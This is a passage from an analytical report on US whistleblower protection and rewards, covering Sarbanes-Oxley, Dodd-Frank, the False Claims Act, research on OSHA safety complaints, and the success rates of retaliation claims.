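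Moberly called the evidence that employees reported more after Sarbanes-Oxley "at best, inconclusive". He was more confident that the Act had failed to protect the people who did report, since few of them won their retaliation claims. He also counted at least nine new federal anti-retaliation laws in the decade after 2002, many of them modelled on the Act even though no one had yet shown that it increased reporting.

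### What Dodd-Frank added

After the financial crisis, Congress passed Dodd-Frank, which kept the Sarbanes-Oxley protections and added a separate system run by the SEC.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Dodd-Frank (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | The SEC |
| Reward | None | 10% to 30% of the money collected, in cases with sanctions above $1 million |
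| Anonymous reports | To the company's audit committee | To the SEC, through a lawyer |
| Lost pay if a retaliation claim succeeds | Paid once, with interest | Paid twice over, with interest |
| How a retaliation claim starts | At the Department of Labor, within 180 days | In federal court, generally within six years |

To qualify for a reward, a whistleblower must volunteer original information before the SEC asks for it. The SEC pays rewards from a fund of money it collects from companies and people who broke the law. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC pays a higher percentage to whistleblowers whose information was especially significant, who helped its staff, or who used their company's internal reporting system. It also pays a lower percentage to those who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it.

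The option to report anonymously through a lawyer may protect people better than the right to sue, as anonymity seems to have done for federal employees. Whistleblowers who use a lawyer don't have to give the SEC their name until it is about to pay them a reward.

The SEC received about 3,000 tips in fiscal 2012, the programme's first full year, and about 6,900 in 2020. The total passed 12,000 in 2021 and 18,000 in 2023, and reached about 27,000 in 2025. But two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the 2025 total would have been about 15,000, still roughly five times as many as in 2012.

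We can't tell from this growth how much protection matters, because Dodd-Frank introduced the rewards, the anonymous channel and the doubled back pay together. Many of the people who send tips also don't risk a job by doing so. In 2025, 28% of tips were about market manipulation and 27% about fraudulent investment offerings, which investors and other outsiders can often spot. Only 11% were about companies' disclosures and accounts, where employees are most likely to know something that outsiders don't. The amount of fraud may also have changed, and publicity about large rewards has made the programme better known.

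Total rewards vary greatly from year to year. The SEC paid more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025. In 2026 the total rose to more than $158 million, in 65 individual awards, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The rewards are large, but very few people receive one. Even without the two prolific senders, the SEC received about 300 tips in 2025 for every person it rewarded. This comparison is rough because rewards usually come years after the tip, and the SEC received fewer tips in those earlier years.

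### How one ruling changed where it pays to report

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns data centres, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. He says the company dismissed him for it. He missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because he had not told the SEC. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the justices held that someone who has told only their employer doesn't qualify. The ruling overrode a 2011 SEC rule meant to protect people who reported internally.

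Suppose an accountant at a listed company finds false invoices and wants to tell the finance director. If she tells only him and loses her job, she can use only Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives her 180 days to bring a claim and lets her recover her lost pay. If she writes to the SEC before telling him, she can also use Dodd-Frank, which gives her years to sue and lets her recover twice her lost pay. She may also get a reward. Dodd-Frank protects her even if the company punishes her for what she told the finance director and never learns that she wrote to the SEC. A careful lawyer would advise her to contact the SEC before speaking to anyone at work, even if she would rather let the company fix the problem.

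The evidence that people changed their behaviour is weak. The SEC received about 18% more tips in fiscal 2018, the year of the ruling, after increases of 6% to 8% in each of the three years before. We would expect a larger increase if some employees who would once have told only their employer now told the SEC too. But a month after the ruling, the SEC announced its largest rewards up to that time, $83 million for three people, and that news could also have brought in tips. The number of tips fell slightly in 2019, so if the ruling did cause the 2018 increase, it seems to have raised the number once rather than started a lasting trend.

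The case reveals another problem with using the number of tips to judge protection. The Supreme Court gave employees a new reason to send tips when it reduced the number of people Dodd-Frank protects, so a higher count could result from weaker protection.

### Do larger rewards bring in more reports?

The False Claims Act has offered rewards for much longer than Dodd-Frank. Congress passed it in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and increased the rewards in 1986. The act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The whistleblower gets 15% to 25% if the Justice Department joins the case and succeeds, or 25% to 30% if the whistleblower wins without it. The court keeps the suit secret at first, usually for about two years, so that the department can investigate without the company knowing.

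Dyck and colleagues used this law to test whether money motivates employees to expose fraud. Fraud against the government is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, so employees there have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for the number of management layers at companies in each industry. But the percentages imply a small healthcare sample, in which employees exposed about seven of roughly 17 frauds. Healthcare workers may also have other reasons to speak up, such as harm to patients.

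Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, provide stronger evidence because they study three federal appeals court rulings that each changed whistleblowers' rewards only in that court's region. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power to interfere in settlements, which gave whistleblowers more room to bargain. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit held that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. In the Seventh Circuit, a ruling that Dey and her coauthors date to 2007 allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Since whistleblowers receive a share of the money recovered, each ruling made a successful suit more valuable to them.

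The researchers then used data on 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012 to compare how the number of lawsuits changed in the affected district courts and in the rest of the country. The rulings increased filings by 6.9%. The average district court received about three suits a year, so this is roughly one more suit per court every five years. The effect is modest, although a single suit can expose a fraud worth millions.

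Dey and her coauthors found no fall in filings elsewhere, so the whole increase is unlikely to have come from whistleblowers moving their suits to courts with better terms, as they can sometimes do. Other causes are harder to rule out because only three regions changed. If something else happened in one of them at about the same time, such as a growth in law firms that specialise in these suits, it could account for a good part of the result.

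The additional suits don't seem to have been worse than the usual ones. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating suits in the affected courts, which it would have little reason to do if more of them were obviously weak. It also joined a slightly larger share of them, and slightly more ended in a settlement. But these outcomes are imperfect measures of quality. The 1994 ruling directly changed how settlements worked, and a company facing larger damages may settle even a weak case. The department might also have joined more cases to monitor settlements. As a check, the researchers looked at suits the department had brought without a whistleblower. The rulings had much smaller effects on those, so a general change in the department's behaviour probably doesn't explain the findings.

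In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested rewards in a laboratory experiment. Participants worked in groups that represented firms, and could report lawbreaking that benefited the firm at the public's expense. The researchers varied whether whistleblowers received money and whether other people could express approval or disapproval of them. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report. They also did little to weaken the effect of social approval, despite a common worry that people who would report out of duty will hold back if others might think they did it for money.

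Social judgement encouraged reporting when the public knew how much harm the lawbreaking did, and discouraged it when the public knew less. It could therefore discourage people from reporting complicated frauds, whose victims may not realise they have lost anything. As in other laboratory experiments, though, the participants were not risking their careers.

### What happened to the people who sued

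Dey and colleagues also examined how companies responded to whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act. Among 897 employees who had first reported the problem inside the company, most said the company ignored them, and only 6% said it opened an investigation. According to their court filings, companies fired 37% of them and harassed or threatened many others. Only about a fifth described no retaliation. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and employees whose companies fixed the problem would have had less reason to sue.

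Whistleblowers' long-term career outcomes were better than Dyck and his coauthors had suggested. Of 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could trace on a networking site, about half found a next job at least as good as the old one. The average gap between jobs was a little over a year. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, so this sample probably overstates how well whistleblowers do.

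The researchers compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies, using the median income of each person's neighbourhood to estimate their income. By this measure, whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7% to 9%) lower, even ten years later. The true loss could be much larger, because the measure shows no loss for someone who loses half their salary but stays in the same house.

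The researchers compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's typical share (20%). At $6,500 a year, the losses would take more than 21 years to add up to that amount. The expected reward is also more than ten times the $12,000 that legal compensation was worth to the worker in the first section's illustrative example.

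But hardly anyone receives the expected amount. More than four in five suits bring no settlement, and a few very large cases raise the average among those that do. The money arrives about four years after the suit on average, and lawyers take part of it. A worker who lives from month to month may not be able to accept these odds, even if one with savings might.

### The case against rewards

When rewards under the False Claims Act increased, the share of suits in which the employee had first complained internally did not fall, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small drop. This eases critics' concern that rewards encourage employees to skip their own company, which could often fix a problem faster than the government. Employees who complained internally mostly went to their supervisor or top management. They used hotlines only 2% to 4% of the time, although complaints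 that a hotline resolved would not have ended up in court. The study can't show whether employees gave the company enough time to respond, so some may have mentioned the problem to a manager shortly before they sued.

Rewards could also tempt people to wait. If a whistleblower gets 20% of the money recovered, reporting a $5 million fraud today would earn $1 million. If the fraud grows to $10 million by next year, reporting it then would earn $2 million. The False Claims Act discourages waiting because a second person can't sue over the same fraud. In this example, a whistleblower who cares only about money gains by waiting only if the chance that someone else reports first is below 50%. Waiting is risky when dozens of employees know about the fraud, but it may seem safe to someone who is the only witness. The SEC reduces rewards for whistleblowers who delay unreasonably, as it did eight times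 in 2025.

People who helped commit a fraud often know the most about it, and a rule that excluded them entirely from rewards would keep many of the best witnesses away. Some people object to paying them, and the SEC compromises by paying them less. In 2025, it reduced four rewards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

The administrative burden is harder to dismiss. The SEC had to process thousands of tips from two people, and it denied rewards to 275 people in 2025. It can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for rewards, and it barred five that year. Making it easy to report creates some of this work, but a smaller agency that copied the programme without a way to sort tips quickly could be overwhelmed.

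### Can rewards replace protection?

*SOX and Whistleblowing* argued in 2007 that only laws offering rewards were truly effective, and recommended adding rewards to Sarbanes-Oxley. Later evidence supports adding rewards more strongly than it supports the claim that only reward laws work. The False Claims Act both pays rewards and forbids retaliation, so the three court rulings show what happens when rewards increase for people who already have protection. They can't show whether rewards would work as well without that protection.

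There are good reasons to think protection would still matter. A reward comes late, if it comes at all, while the employer can retaliate immediately. Back pay and reinstatement don't depend on whether the government wins its case against the company. A worker who reports in good faith but turns out to be wrong gets no reward, but can still have a valid retaliation claim.

Rewards depend less on protection when nobody at the company knows who sent the tip, or when the whistleblower is a competitor or an investor with no job to lose. They can also help people whom protection has failed, because a large enough reward can pay for a new career. A court can order a company to rehire a whistleblower, but it can't make other companies in the industry hire them.

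Rewards also depend on the government collecting money. The SEC's programme pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the False Claims Act pays only when the government has lost money and gets some of it back. An employee who reports a safety hazard before anyone is hurt may prevent enormous harm without producing a fine. That employee's decision to report still depends largely on how much they would lose if they were fired.

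## Do workers report more when being fired costs them less?

The best evidence on this question comes from workplace safety in the United States. OSHA, which investigates retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, also takes complaints about hazards at work. It pays no rewards for these complaints, so researchers don't have to separate the effect of protection from that of rewards, as they do with Dodd-Frank. OSHA and its state counterparts received about 1.1 million complaints between 2003 and mid-2023, enough for researchers to see whether workers complain more after something changes in their area.

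### Larger unemployment benefits

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used large increases in unemployment benefits as a natural experiment. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. Most of the effect came from companies where the researchers judged retaliation more likely, based on poor relations with employees, weak internal controls and weak monitoring.

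This evidence is about what workers lose from retaliation, not about anti-retaliation law. A state that raises benefits doesn't forbid employers to punish workers who report, or give fired whistleblowers a new right to sue. Higher benefits reduce L, the loss from retaliation in the first section's expected-loss formula, even for someone who never brings a claim.

A warehouse worker who earns $700 a week and needs 20 weeks to find another job would lose $14,000 in pay if fired. Unemployment benefits of $300 a week would reduce the loss to $8,000, and raising them to $375 a week would reduce it to $6,500. That increase cuts the remaining loss by almost a fifth, whereas legal compensation cut the expected loss by only 6% in the first section's example. Benefits also arrive much sooner than a court award, and the worker doesn't have to prove that the employer was retaliating.

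Unemployment benefits aren't certain, though, because employers can contest a claim. A company that wants to punish a whistleblower can try to block their benefits as well as fire them. Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury (2025), in *Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up*, found signs that employers' appeals deter people from claiming. Low-wage workers were less likely to claim than median-wage workers, and their employers were more likely to appeal.

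The main difficulty with the study is that higher unemployment benefits may change more than workers' fear of dismissal. Lusher, Schnorr and Taylor (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Worker Indiscipline Device?*, used checkout scanner data to show that cashiers became slightly less productive when benefits were more generous. If factory workers also become less careful, there may be more hazards, and complaints and violations would then both rise even if workers were no more willing to report.

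Employers may behave differently too. Keum and Meier (2023) argue in *License to Layoff?* that managers hold back from layoffs because of the harm to workers, and that they hold back less when benefits are better. According to Columbia Business School's *Could a more robust social safety net prove a boon to business?*, companies that were doing worse than their industry laid off 4.3% of their workers, and a 10% increase in benefits raised this to about 5.1%. If managers also feel freer to fire whistleblowers, then complaints rose even though workers had more reason to keep quiet. But the extra layoffs might also have led to more complaints, because people who have just lost their jobs can complain without fear of being fired.

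The comparison between companies is the best reason to think that fear explains the result. Careless work and layoffs should increase complaints at many kinds of company, not mainly at those likely to retaliate. The comparison isn't a perfect test, because companies with weak controls and bad staff relations probably also have more hazards to report.

Dahl and Knepper found a similar pattern in complaints about sexual harassment. After North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance programme following the Great Recession, the share of harassment charges there that the federal equal employment agency found to have merit rose by more than 30%. Victims with less conclusive evidence had probably stopped coming forward. Careless work can't easily explain this result. It comes from a single state, but it suggests that the cost of losing a job affects harassment complaints as well as safety complaints.

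### Courts that limited the right to fire

The studies of benefits don't show whether a law against retaliation is enough to change what workers do. In *Whistleblowing*, a review of research on companies, Bigus and Momsen (2023) knew of no studies except experiments that had tested whether legal protection increases reporting. The closest substitute is a study of injuries.

Since the late nineteenth century, American courts have generally let employers dismiss workers for any reason, a doctrine called at-will employment. In 1959 California's courts made an exception for employees who refused to commit perjury. This became the public policy exception, a state court rule that lets workers sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy. A 1973 case extended it to workers who claimed compensation for an injury, and a 1981 case extended it to whistleblowers. Fifteen states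 had adopted the exception by 1980, and 42 by 1990.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used these different dates to estimate the effect on injuries. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), describes their two measures. The first counts OSHA inspections prompted by accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. The second counts deaths at work that states reported to the National Safety Council. Employers find accidents this serious hard to hide, so these counts depend less on workers' willingness to speak up than a count of minor injuries would.

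The researchers compared changes in injury rates in states that adopted the exception with changes over the same years in states that had not. For example, if the rate fell from 100 to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 91 in the second, they would attribute the gap between 80 and 91, about 12%, to the exception. They estimated that the exception lowered the injury rate by 11% to 13%. Some versions of the statistical model gave slightly smaller estimates, and in the strictest version the fall was just under 11% and only marginally significant. The two measures of injuries gave almost the same result, although they covered different years and sets of states.

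States that adopted the exception might have become safer anyway, for example because they had stronger labour movements or were losing heavy industry. Several facts make this less likely. Judges can create an exception only when a suitable case comes before them, and earlier researchers had found that neither politics nor the economy predicted when a state would adopt this one. Injury rates in the adopting states had followed the same trend as elsewhere before the change, then fell further in the year after it and stayed lower for at least five years. Fatal injuries outside work, which the exception should not affect, did not fall in the same way, and the share of jobs in manufacturing hardly changed.

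These findings call for caution because comparisons between states can produce large effects that don't hold up. Some states also adopted a "good faith" exception, which courts have mainly applied to disputes about the timing of a dismissal. In one version of the model, that exception seemed to reduce injuries by 18%, more than the public policy exception did. With stricter controls, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the public policy exception was much more stable.

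The abstract also states that the spread of the exception explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The 14% is a share of the decline, not of all deaths. Between 1980 and 1994, the years used in the calculation, the share of US workers in states with the exception rose from 39% to 84%, an increase of 45 percentage points. If the exception reduces deaths by 12.4% where it applies, its spread reduced deaths nationally by about 5.6%. The actual rate fell by 41%, from 7.5 to 4.4 deaths per 100,000 workers. Since 5.6 is about 14% of 41, most of the decline had other causes.

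### Fewer injuries don't necessarily mean more reports

Johnson and his coauthors measured injuries, not reports. Injuries could have fallen even if no additional worker reported anything, because employers who expected more complaints might have removed hazards in advance.

The exception also protected workers who weren't reporting wrongdoing, such as those who claimed compensation for an injury. These claims can raise the employer's insurance premiums. By some estimates, up to half of eligible injuries never lead to a claim, and in one survey 20% of workers feared they could lose their job if they filed one. If the exception reduced that fear, employers had a financial reason to prevent injuries even if no one reported a safety violation. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980, before the 1981 case extended it to whistleblowers, so any early gains in those states probably had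 more to do with compensation claims than with whistleblowing.

The researchers did find signs that employers made workplaces safer. They looked at inspections that OSHA schedules in advance for particular industries or hazards, because complaints don't trigger these inspections. Outside construction, the total severity of the violations inspectors found was 13.5% lower after a state adopted the exception. But this estimate comes from the strictest version of the model, and the simplest versions showed hardly any change.

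Unionised workplaces gained most from the exception, even though union contracts often already protected workers from unfair dismissal. Injuries there fell by about 20%, while the change at workplaces without a union was not statistically significant. Unions tell members about their rights, help them fill in forms and sometimes take up their cases. A legal right seems to have more effect when someone helps workers use it. Because far fewer Americans belong to unions now than in the 1980s, a similar rule might have less effect today.

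### Why most statutes had less effect

State legislatures passed laws against the same kinds of dismissal, but the results were weaker. Thirty-five states enacted whistleblower statutes. In the simplest version of the model, these statutes reduced serious injuries by about 8%. Estimates from other versions ranged from 5% to 11%, and some of these estimates were not statistically significant. The estimates for deaths were smaller and never significant. Thirty-five states also passed statutes to protect workers who claimed compensation for injuries, and these had no detectable effect.

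Johnson and colleagues think the size of the penalty explains the difference. Under the public policy exception, a worker can sue for lost pay and for punitive damages, which have no fixed upper limit. Most statutes allow only compensation, and many make it hard to bring a claim. The few statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than the others. The published abstract therefore concludes that statutory protections also improved safety, but only when employers faced strong enough penalties for violating them.

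Punitive damages could easily make that much difference. In the first section's example, an employer that retaliated could expect to pay $30,000 in damages, partly because only one victim in ten brought a claim and won. If each winner also received $1 million in punitive damages, the expected payment would rise to $130,000. Large awards also give lawyers a reason to look for clients and explain their rights, so more victims might bring claims.

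Other explanations are possible. Few statutes allowed punitive damages, so the comparison depends on a few states, which may have differed in other ways. A statute also adds little where workers can already sue under the public policy exception. As in the earlier comparisons between states, a scandal that led to a statute may have had its own effect.

Legislatures can also allow punitive damages, so the findings don't show that judges write better rules than legislators. Many existing laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, don't allow them. The federal workplace safety act of 1970 bans retaliation but sets no fines for employers who break the ban. In a 1990 government survey, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

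### Publicity about complaints that led to action

In the surveys of federal employees, many of those who saw wrongdoing but didn't report it thought that nothing would be done if they did. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied what happens when workers learn that the regulator does act. OSHA announces some of its fines in press releases that name the employer and describe the violations. Since 2009, most of its regional offices have issued one when the penalty is above $40,000, a cutoff that OSHA gave to its staff but not to the public. A factory fined $42,000 will therefore usually get a press release and one fined $38,000 will not, even if their violations are similar.

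For each of 554 press releases, the researchers counted complaints about workplaces in the same industry and county. They compared the change in complaints with the change in other counties of the same state where OSHA had inspected the same industry at about the same time but had imposed a fine below the cutoff. In the six months after a press release, complaints rose by about 15% relative to those other counties, or from about 4.7 to 5.5 in an average county. Together, the press releases produced about 400 additional complaints.

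To get a large enough sample, Heese and Leonelli included fines up to $30,000 above or below the cutoff, so some of the violations they compared were not very similar. If workplaces with higher fines are in places where conditions are getting worse, complaints could rise there even without a press release. But complaints had not been rising faster in those counties beforehand, and the effect was larger when the researchers used only fines within $20,000 of the cutoff. They also found no sign that inspectors adjusted fines to fall on one side of the cutoff. The result held when they left out manufacturing or construction, the two largest industries in the sample, and when they left out the pandemic period.

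The press releases didn't change anyone's legal rights or offer a reward, so the increase must have come from what workers learned. The effect varied with the content of the press release and where it appeared.

| Condition | Increase in complaints when true | Increase when false |
|---|---|---|
| The press release explains how to complain to OSHA | 19% | Not significant |
| A worker's complaint had led to the inspection | 37% | 9% |
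| News outlets covered the press release | 20% | Not significant |
| The state has an above-median share of union members | 20% | Not significant |
| The workplace is far from its OSHA office | 35% | 9% |

The figures for inspections that began with a worker's complaint suggest that people are more willing to report when they see that an earlier report got results. But OSHA didn't choose these cases at random, so they may come from places where workers were already more willing to complain and where a new example might have more influence. Workers also seem to have learned what counts as a violation. Complaints about the kinds of hazard described in a press release rose by about 35%, while complaints about other hazards did not rise significantly.

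Workers who are afraid may still not respond to such information. In states with few union members, press releases had no significant effect, and Heese and Leonelli suggest that workers there worry more about retaliation. Unions also pass on news, so fear may not be the only reason. The public policy exception also had the most effect where unions were strong. Higher unemployment benefits, by contrast, had the most effect at companies with poor employee relations. Workers may find benefits easier to rely on because they can collect them without knowing much law or finding a lawyer.

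What an organisation publicises may also matter. Hellegaard (2016) describes an experiment by the accounting researchers James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, in which vivid promises of protection from retaliation made people less likely to report misconduct. Wainberg's explanation was that a list of protections is also a list of things that can go wrong. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, were mainly about what had happened to the employer. A regulator that wants more reports might therefore do better to publicise its results than to describe its protections in detail, although nobody in the experiment risked a real job.

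The additional complaints seem to have been about as useful as the usual ones. Inspections prompted by complaints rose by 14%, almost as much as the complaints did, and the violations and fines from those inspections rose by 21%. Reported injuries were 48% lower between 7 and 24 months after a press release. It is hard to know how much of that drop came from the complaints, because employers may have improved safety to avoid similar publicity. Injuries were also rare in the sample, with about one every two years per industry in each county, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction.

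The effect on complaints disappeared after about six months. A regulator would therefore need to keep producing and publishing results, but OSHA inspects after only about three in ten complaints. *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes evidence that OSHA seems to set a higher threshold for acting on complaints from workplaces with more Black employees, especially at under-resourced offices. Workers at those sites may have good reason to doubt that a complaint will lead to anything, even if they read about OSHA's results in the newspaper.

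### Fraud and secret programmes

Higher unemployment benefits would help most fraud whistleblowers less than they help warehouse workers. A finance manager who earns $4,000 a week and is out of work for 20 weeks loses $80,000 in pay. The $75 increase in weekly benefits from the earlier example would replace $1,500 of that. Support in proportion to the manager's pay might still affect whether the manager reports fraud, but it would need to last much longer than ordinary benefits. The False Claims Act whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues followed still had lower estimated incomes ten years later.

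People who report safety hazards often have a more personal reason to speak up than people who report accounting fraud, since they or their coworkers could get hurt. The victims of accounting fraud are usually investors whom the employee has never met. Bigus and Momsen cite research in which people were more willing to report theft than false financial statements. If fewer employees are already close to reporting a fraud than a hazard, the same reduction in the cost of being fired will persuade fewer of them to report it.

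The effect of legal protection may also depend on the country. In an experiment that Bigus and Momsen describe, it made American accountants more willing to report false accounts, but not German accountants. The experimenters attributed this to a strong duty of loyalty to employers in Germany and a historical distrust of informers. The three main safety studies all cover the United States, where employers can dismiss most workers unusually easily. Protection may have less effect where the law already makes dismissal difficult, because workers there may fear it less.

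The lesson about publicity probably applies better to fraud. The SEC already publicizes its rewards and how whistleblowers contributed to its cases. But an inspector can often see a missing machine guard in a single visit, while a fraud investigation can take years. By the time the SEC announces a result, the whistleblower's colleagues may have concluded that the report had no effect.

Secret government programmes are even further from the conditions in these studies. Someone who reveals classified information may face prison, but unemployment benefits, or any income support for people who report breaches of a treaty, would help only with the lost salary. The authorities also can't announce which site they inspected or what they found there. They could publish totals, such as 12 reports received in a year and five acted on, but OSHA's press releases gave workers much more information. The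 releases named a local employer, described hazards that people in the same industry could recognise, and often included a telephone number to call.

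## How often do retaliation claims succeed, and why do most fail?

To win a retaliation claim, a worker must prove that the employer retaliated, and most claims that reach a decision fail. Between fiscal 2018 and 2023, OSHA found for the worker in 9 Sarbanes-Oxley cases and dismissed 466. Another 156 cases settled, so about one claim in five brought the worker something. The success rate is low either way, but much lower if settlements don't count as successes.

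### One claim from complaint to appeal

Soon after Sarbanes-Oxley took effect, an employee of Southwest Securities named Getman tried to bring a retaliation claim without a lawyer. She complained to several government agencies before the 90-day deadline, but not to OSHA, which received her complaint two days late. OSHA accepted it anyway. In his 2007 study of more than 700 decisions, Moberly found no other case in which officials excused a late claim on grounds of fairness.

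When OSHA receives a complaint, it tells the employer and the SEC. It then checks that the complaint describes a protected report, an employer who knew about it, some harm to the worker, and circumstances suggesting that the report contributed to the harm. The employer has 20 days to respond. OSHA dismisses the case if the employer has clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated the worker the same way without the report. Otherwise OSHA investigates. The rules give it 60 days to issue findings, but in fiscal 2005 investigations took 127 days on average.

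If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it orders a remedy, which can include an immediate return to work. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Department of Labor, who considers the case from scratch. After the judge's decision, the losing side has 10 days to appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board. The last appeal is to a federal appeals court.

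Getman won at OSHA and before a judge in February 2004. In July 2005 the Review Board overturned her victory for a reason unrelated to the deadline. Moberly counts her as a winner at both levels he studied, so even his short list of winners includes someone who later lost.

### Why the early claims failed

Moberly got OSHA's decisions through a freedom of information request and took the judges' decisions from their public website. In the act's first three years, 491 people filed claims. OSHA decided 361 of these and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6%. Judges decided 93 cases and found for the worker in six, or 6.5%. Neither rate includes settlements or withdrawals. In fiscal 2006, just after the period he studied, OSHA resolved another 159 cases and no worker won.

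Many workers lost before anyone weighed the evidence about why the employer had acted. OSHA gave a specific reason for 324 of its decisions against workers, and in 177 of those, none of its reasons concerned the link between the worker's report and the harm the worker suffered. The same was true of 63 of the 83 cases in which judges gave a specific reason for ruling against the worker.

The judges' most common reason was a missed deadline, in 28 of those 83 cases. One judge dismissed a late claim even though the employer had promised not to raise the deadline while the two sides tried to settle. In another 24 cases, judges held that the act did not cover the employer. Some of these workers worked at privately held subsidiaries of public companies, and the 2002 text was unclear about whether it protected them. In 20 cases, the judge held that the act did not protect what the worker had done,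 often because the worker had reported a kind of misconduct that the act did not cover.

Moberly also thought OSHA was too hard on the workers who got past these obstacles. When the only question left was whether the report had contributed to the harm to the worker, workers won about 11% of cases at OSHA and 56% before judges. He argued that OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof that Congress had designed to favour workers, partly because the agency lacked the money to investigate properly. But the 56% figure comes from only nine cases, five of which workers won. Those nine had cleared every earlier obstacle, so they were probably stronger than the cases OSHA saw.

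Congress copied the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure from a law that protects people who report airline safety problems, and OSHA investigates both kinds of claim under the same burden of proof. Yet from 2003 to 2005, airline workers won 9.8% of the cases that OSHA decided, almost three times the Sarbanes-Oxley rate. The wording of the burden of proof can't explain that gap. Limits on coverage may explain some of it, since an airline mechanic who reports a safety problem has less need to argue about whether the law covers the employer or the subject.

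Workers may also have brought claims that the act did not cover. One advocate had called it "the promised land" for whistleblowers, and Moberly suggests that such praise encouraged people to test its limits.

### OSHA's more recent record

Congress has since removed two of the largest obstacles by doubling the deadline for filing a complaint to 180 days and extending the law to subsidiaries included in a public company's consolidated accounts. Yet OSHA now finds for workers even less often. The table compares Moberly's figures with totals from OSHA's records for fiscal 2018 to 2023, the latest on its statistics page.

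| Sarbanes-Oxley claims at OSHA | 2002–2005 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Found for the worker | 13 | 9 |
| Found for the employer or dismissed | 348 | 466 |
| Settled | 57 | 156 |
| Withdrawn | 72 | 83 |
| Moved to federal court or arbitration | 1 | 89 |
| **Total** | **491** | **803** |
| Win rate, decided cases only | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Wins and settlements as a share of all claims | 14.3% | 20.5% |
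| Wins and settlements, leaving out claims withdrawn or moved | 16.7% | 26.1% |

The success rate for the same 803 claims is 1.9%, 20.5% or 26.1%, depending on how we count successes and claims. Claimants won nine of the 475 cases that OSHA decided, or 1.9%. If we also count settlements as successes, the total rises to 165, which is 20.5% of all the claims and 26.1% of those that OSHA decided or the two sides settled.

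Between the two periods, the win rate fell by almost half, but the share of claims that employers settled rose from 12% to 19%, and the share that OSHA rejected fell from 71% to 58%. Perhaps employers now settle more of the claims they expect to lose, which would leave fewer for OSHA to uphold. OSHA's tables don't give reasons for dismissals, so they can't show whether workers still lose mainly because of legal definitions.

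The 89 claims that workers moved to federal court are another reason for caution, because the tables don't include their outcomes. Workers with good cases and good lawyers have the most to gain from taking a slow claim to a federal jury. Moberly's early figures don't list these moves separately, so some of the 72 withdrawals may also have been claims that workers were taking to court.

The other laws that OSHA enforces have a similar record. Across all of them, OSHA closed about 19,000 retaliation claims in the six years. It found for the worker in 203, and another 4,570 were settled, so about a quarter ended in a win or a settlement. Under the 1970 workplace safety act, workers won 1.5% of decided cases, and 27% of all claims were won or settled.

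OSHA now has fewer people to investigate these claims. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, the whistleblower programme's staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352. The number of new cases per employee therefore rose from about 22 a year to about 29. With less time for each case, investigators may dismiss more claims that deserve a closer look, or press both sides harder to settle.

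The Department of Labor's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with only the workplace safety claims. Retaliation claims under the other 24 laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, would move to a new Office of Civil Rights in the department, along with 38 of the 114 employees. Those laws produce about 30% of the complaints, so the new office would get roughly its share of the current staff, and the move would do little about the staff shortage.

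In 2007, Moberly suggested taking Sarbanes-Oxley cases away from OSHA. He proposed letting workers go straight to federal court, starting with a hearing before a judge, or having another agency, such as the SEC, investigate. The 2027 proposal is closest to the last option, but the new office would mainly have experience with discrimination, not securities fraud. The office would also enforce civil rights laws that protect the department's own staff, veterans and disabled workers.

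### What Murray's case changed

Trevor Murray's case against UBS was about whether his report contributed to his dismissal, a question most of Moberly's claimants never reached. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2024, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurring opinion that the ruling did not "read intent out of the statute", and that a worker must still show an intent to discriminate. This means the worker doesn't have to prove that the employer bore them ill will, but must show that it treated them worse because of the report.

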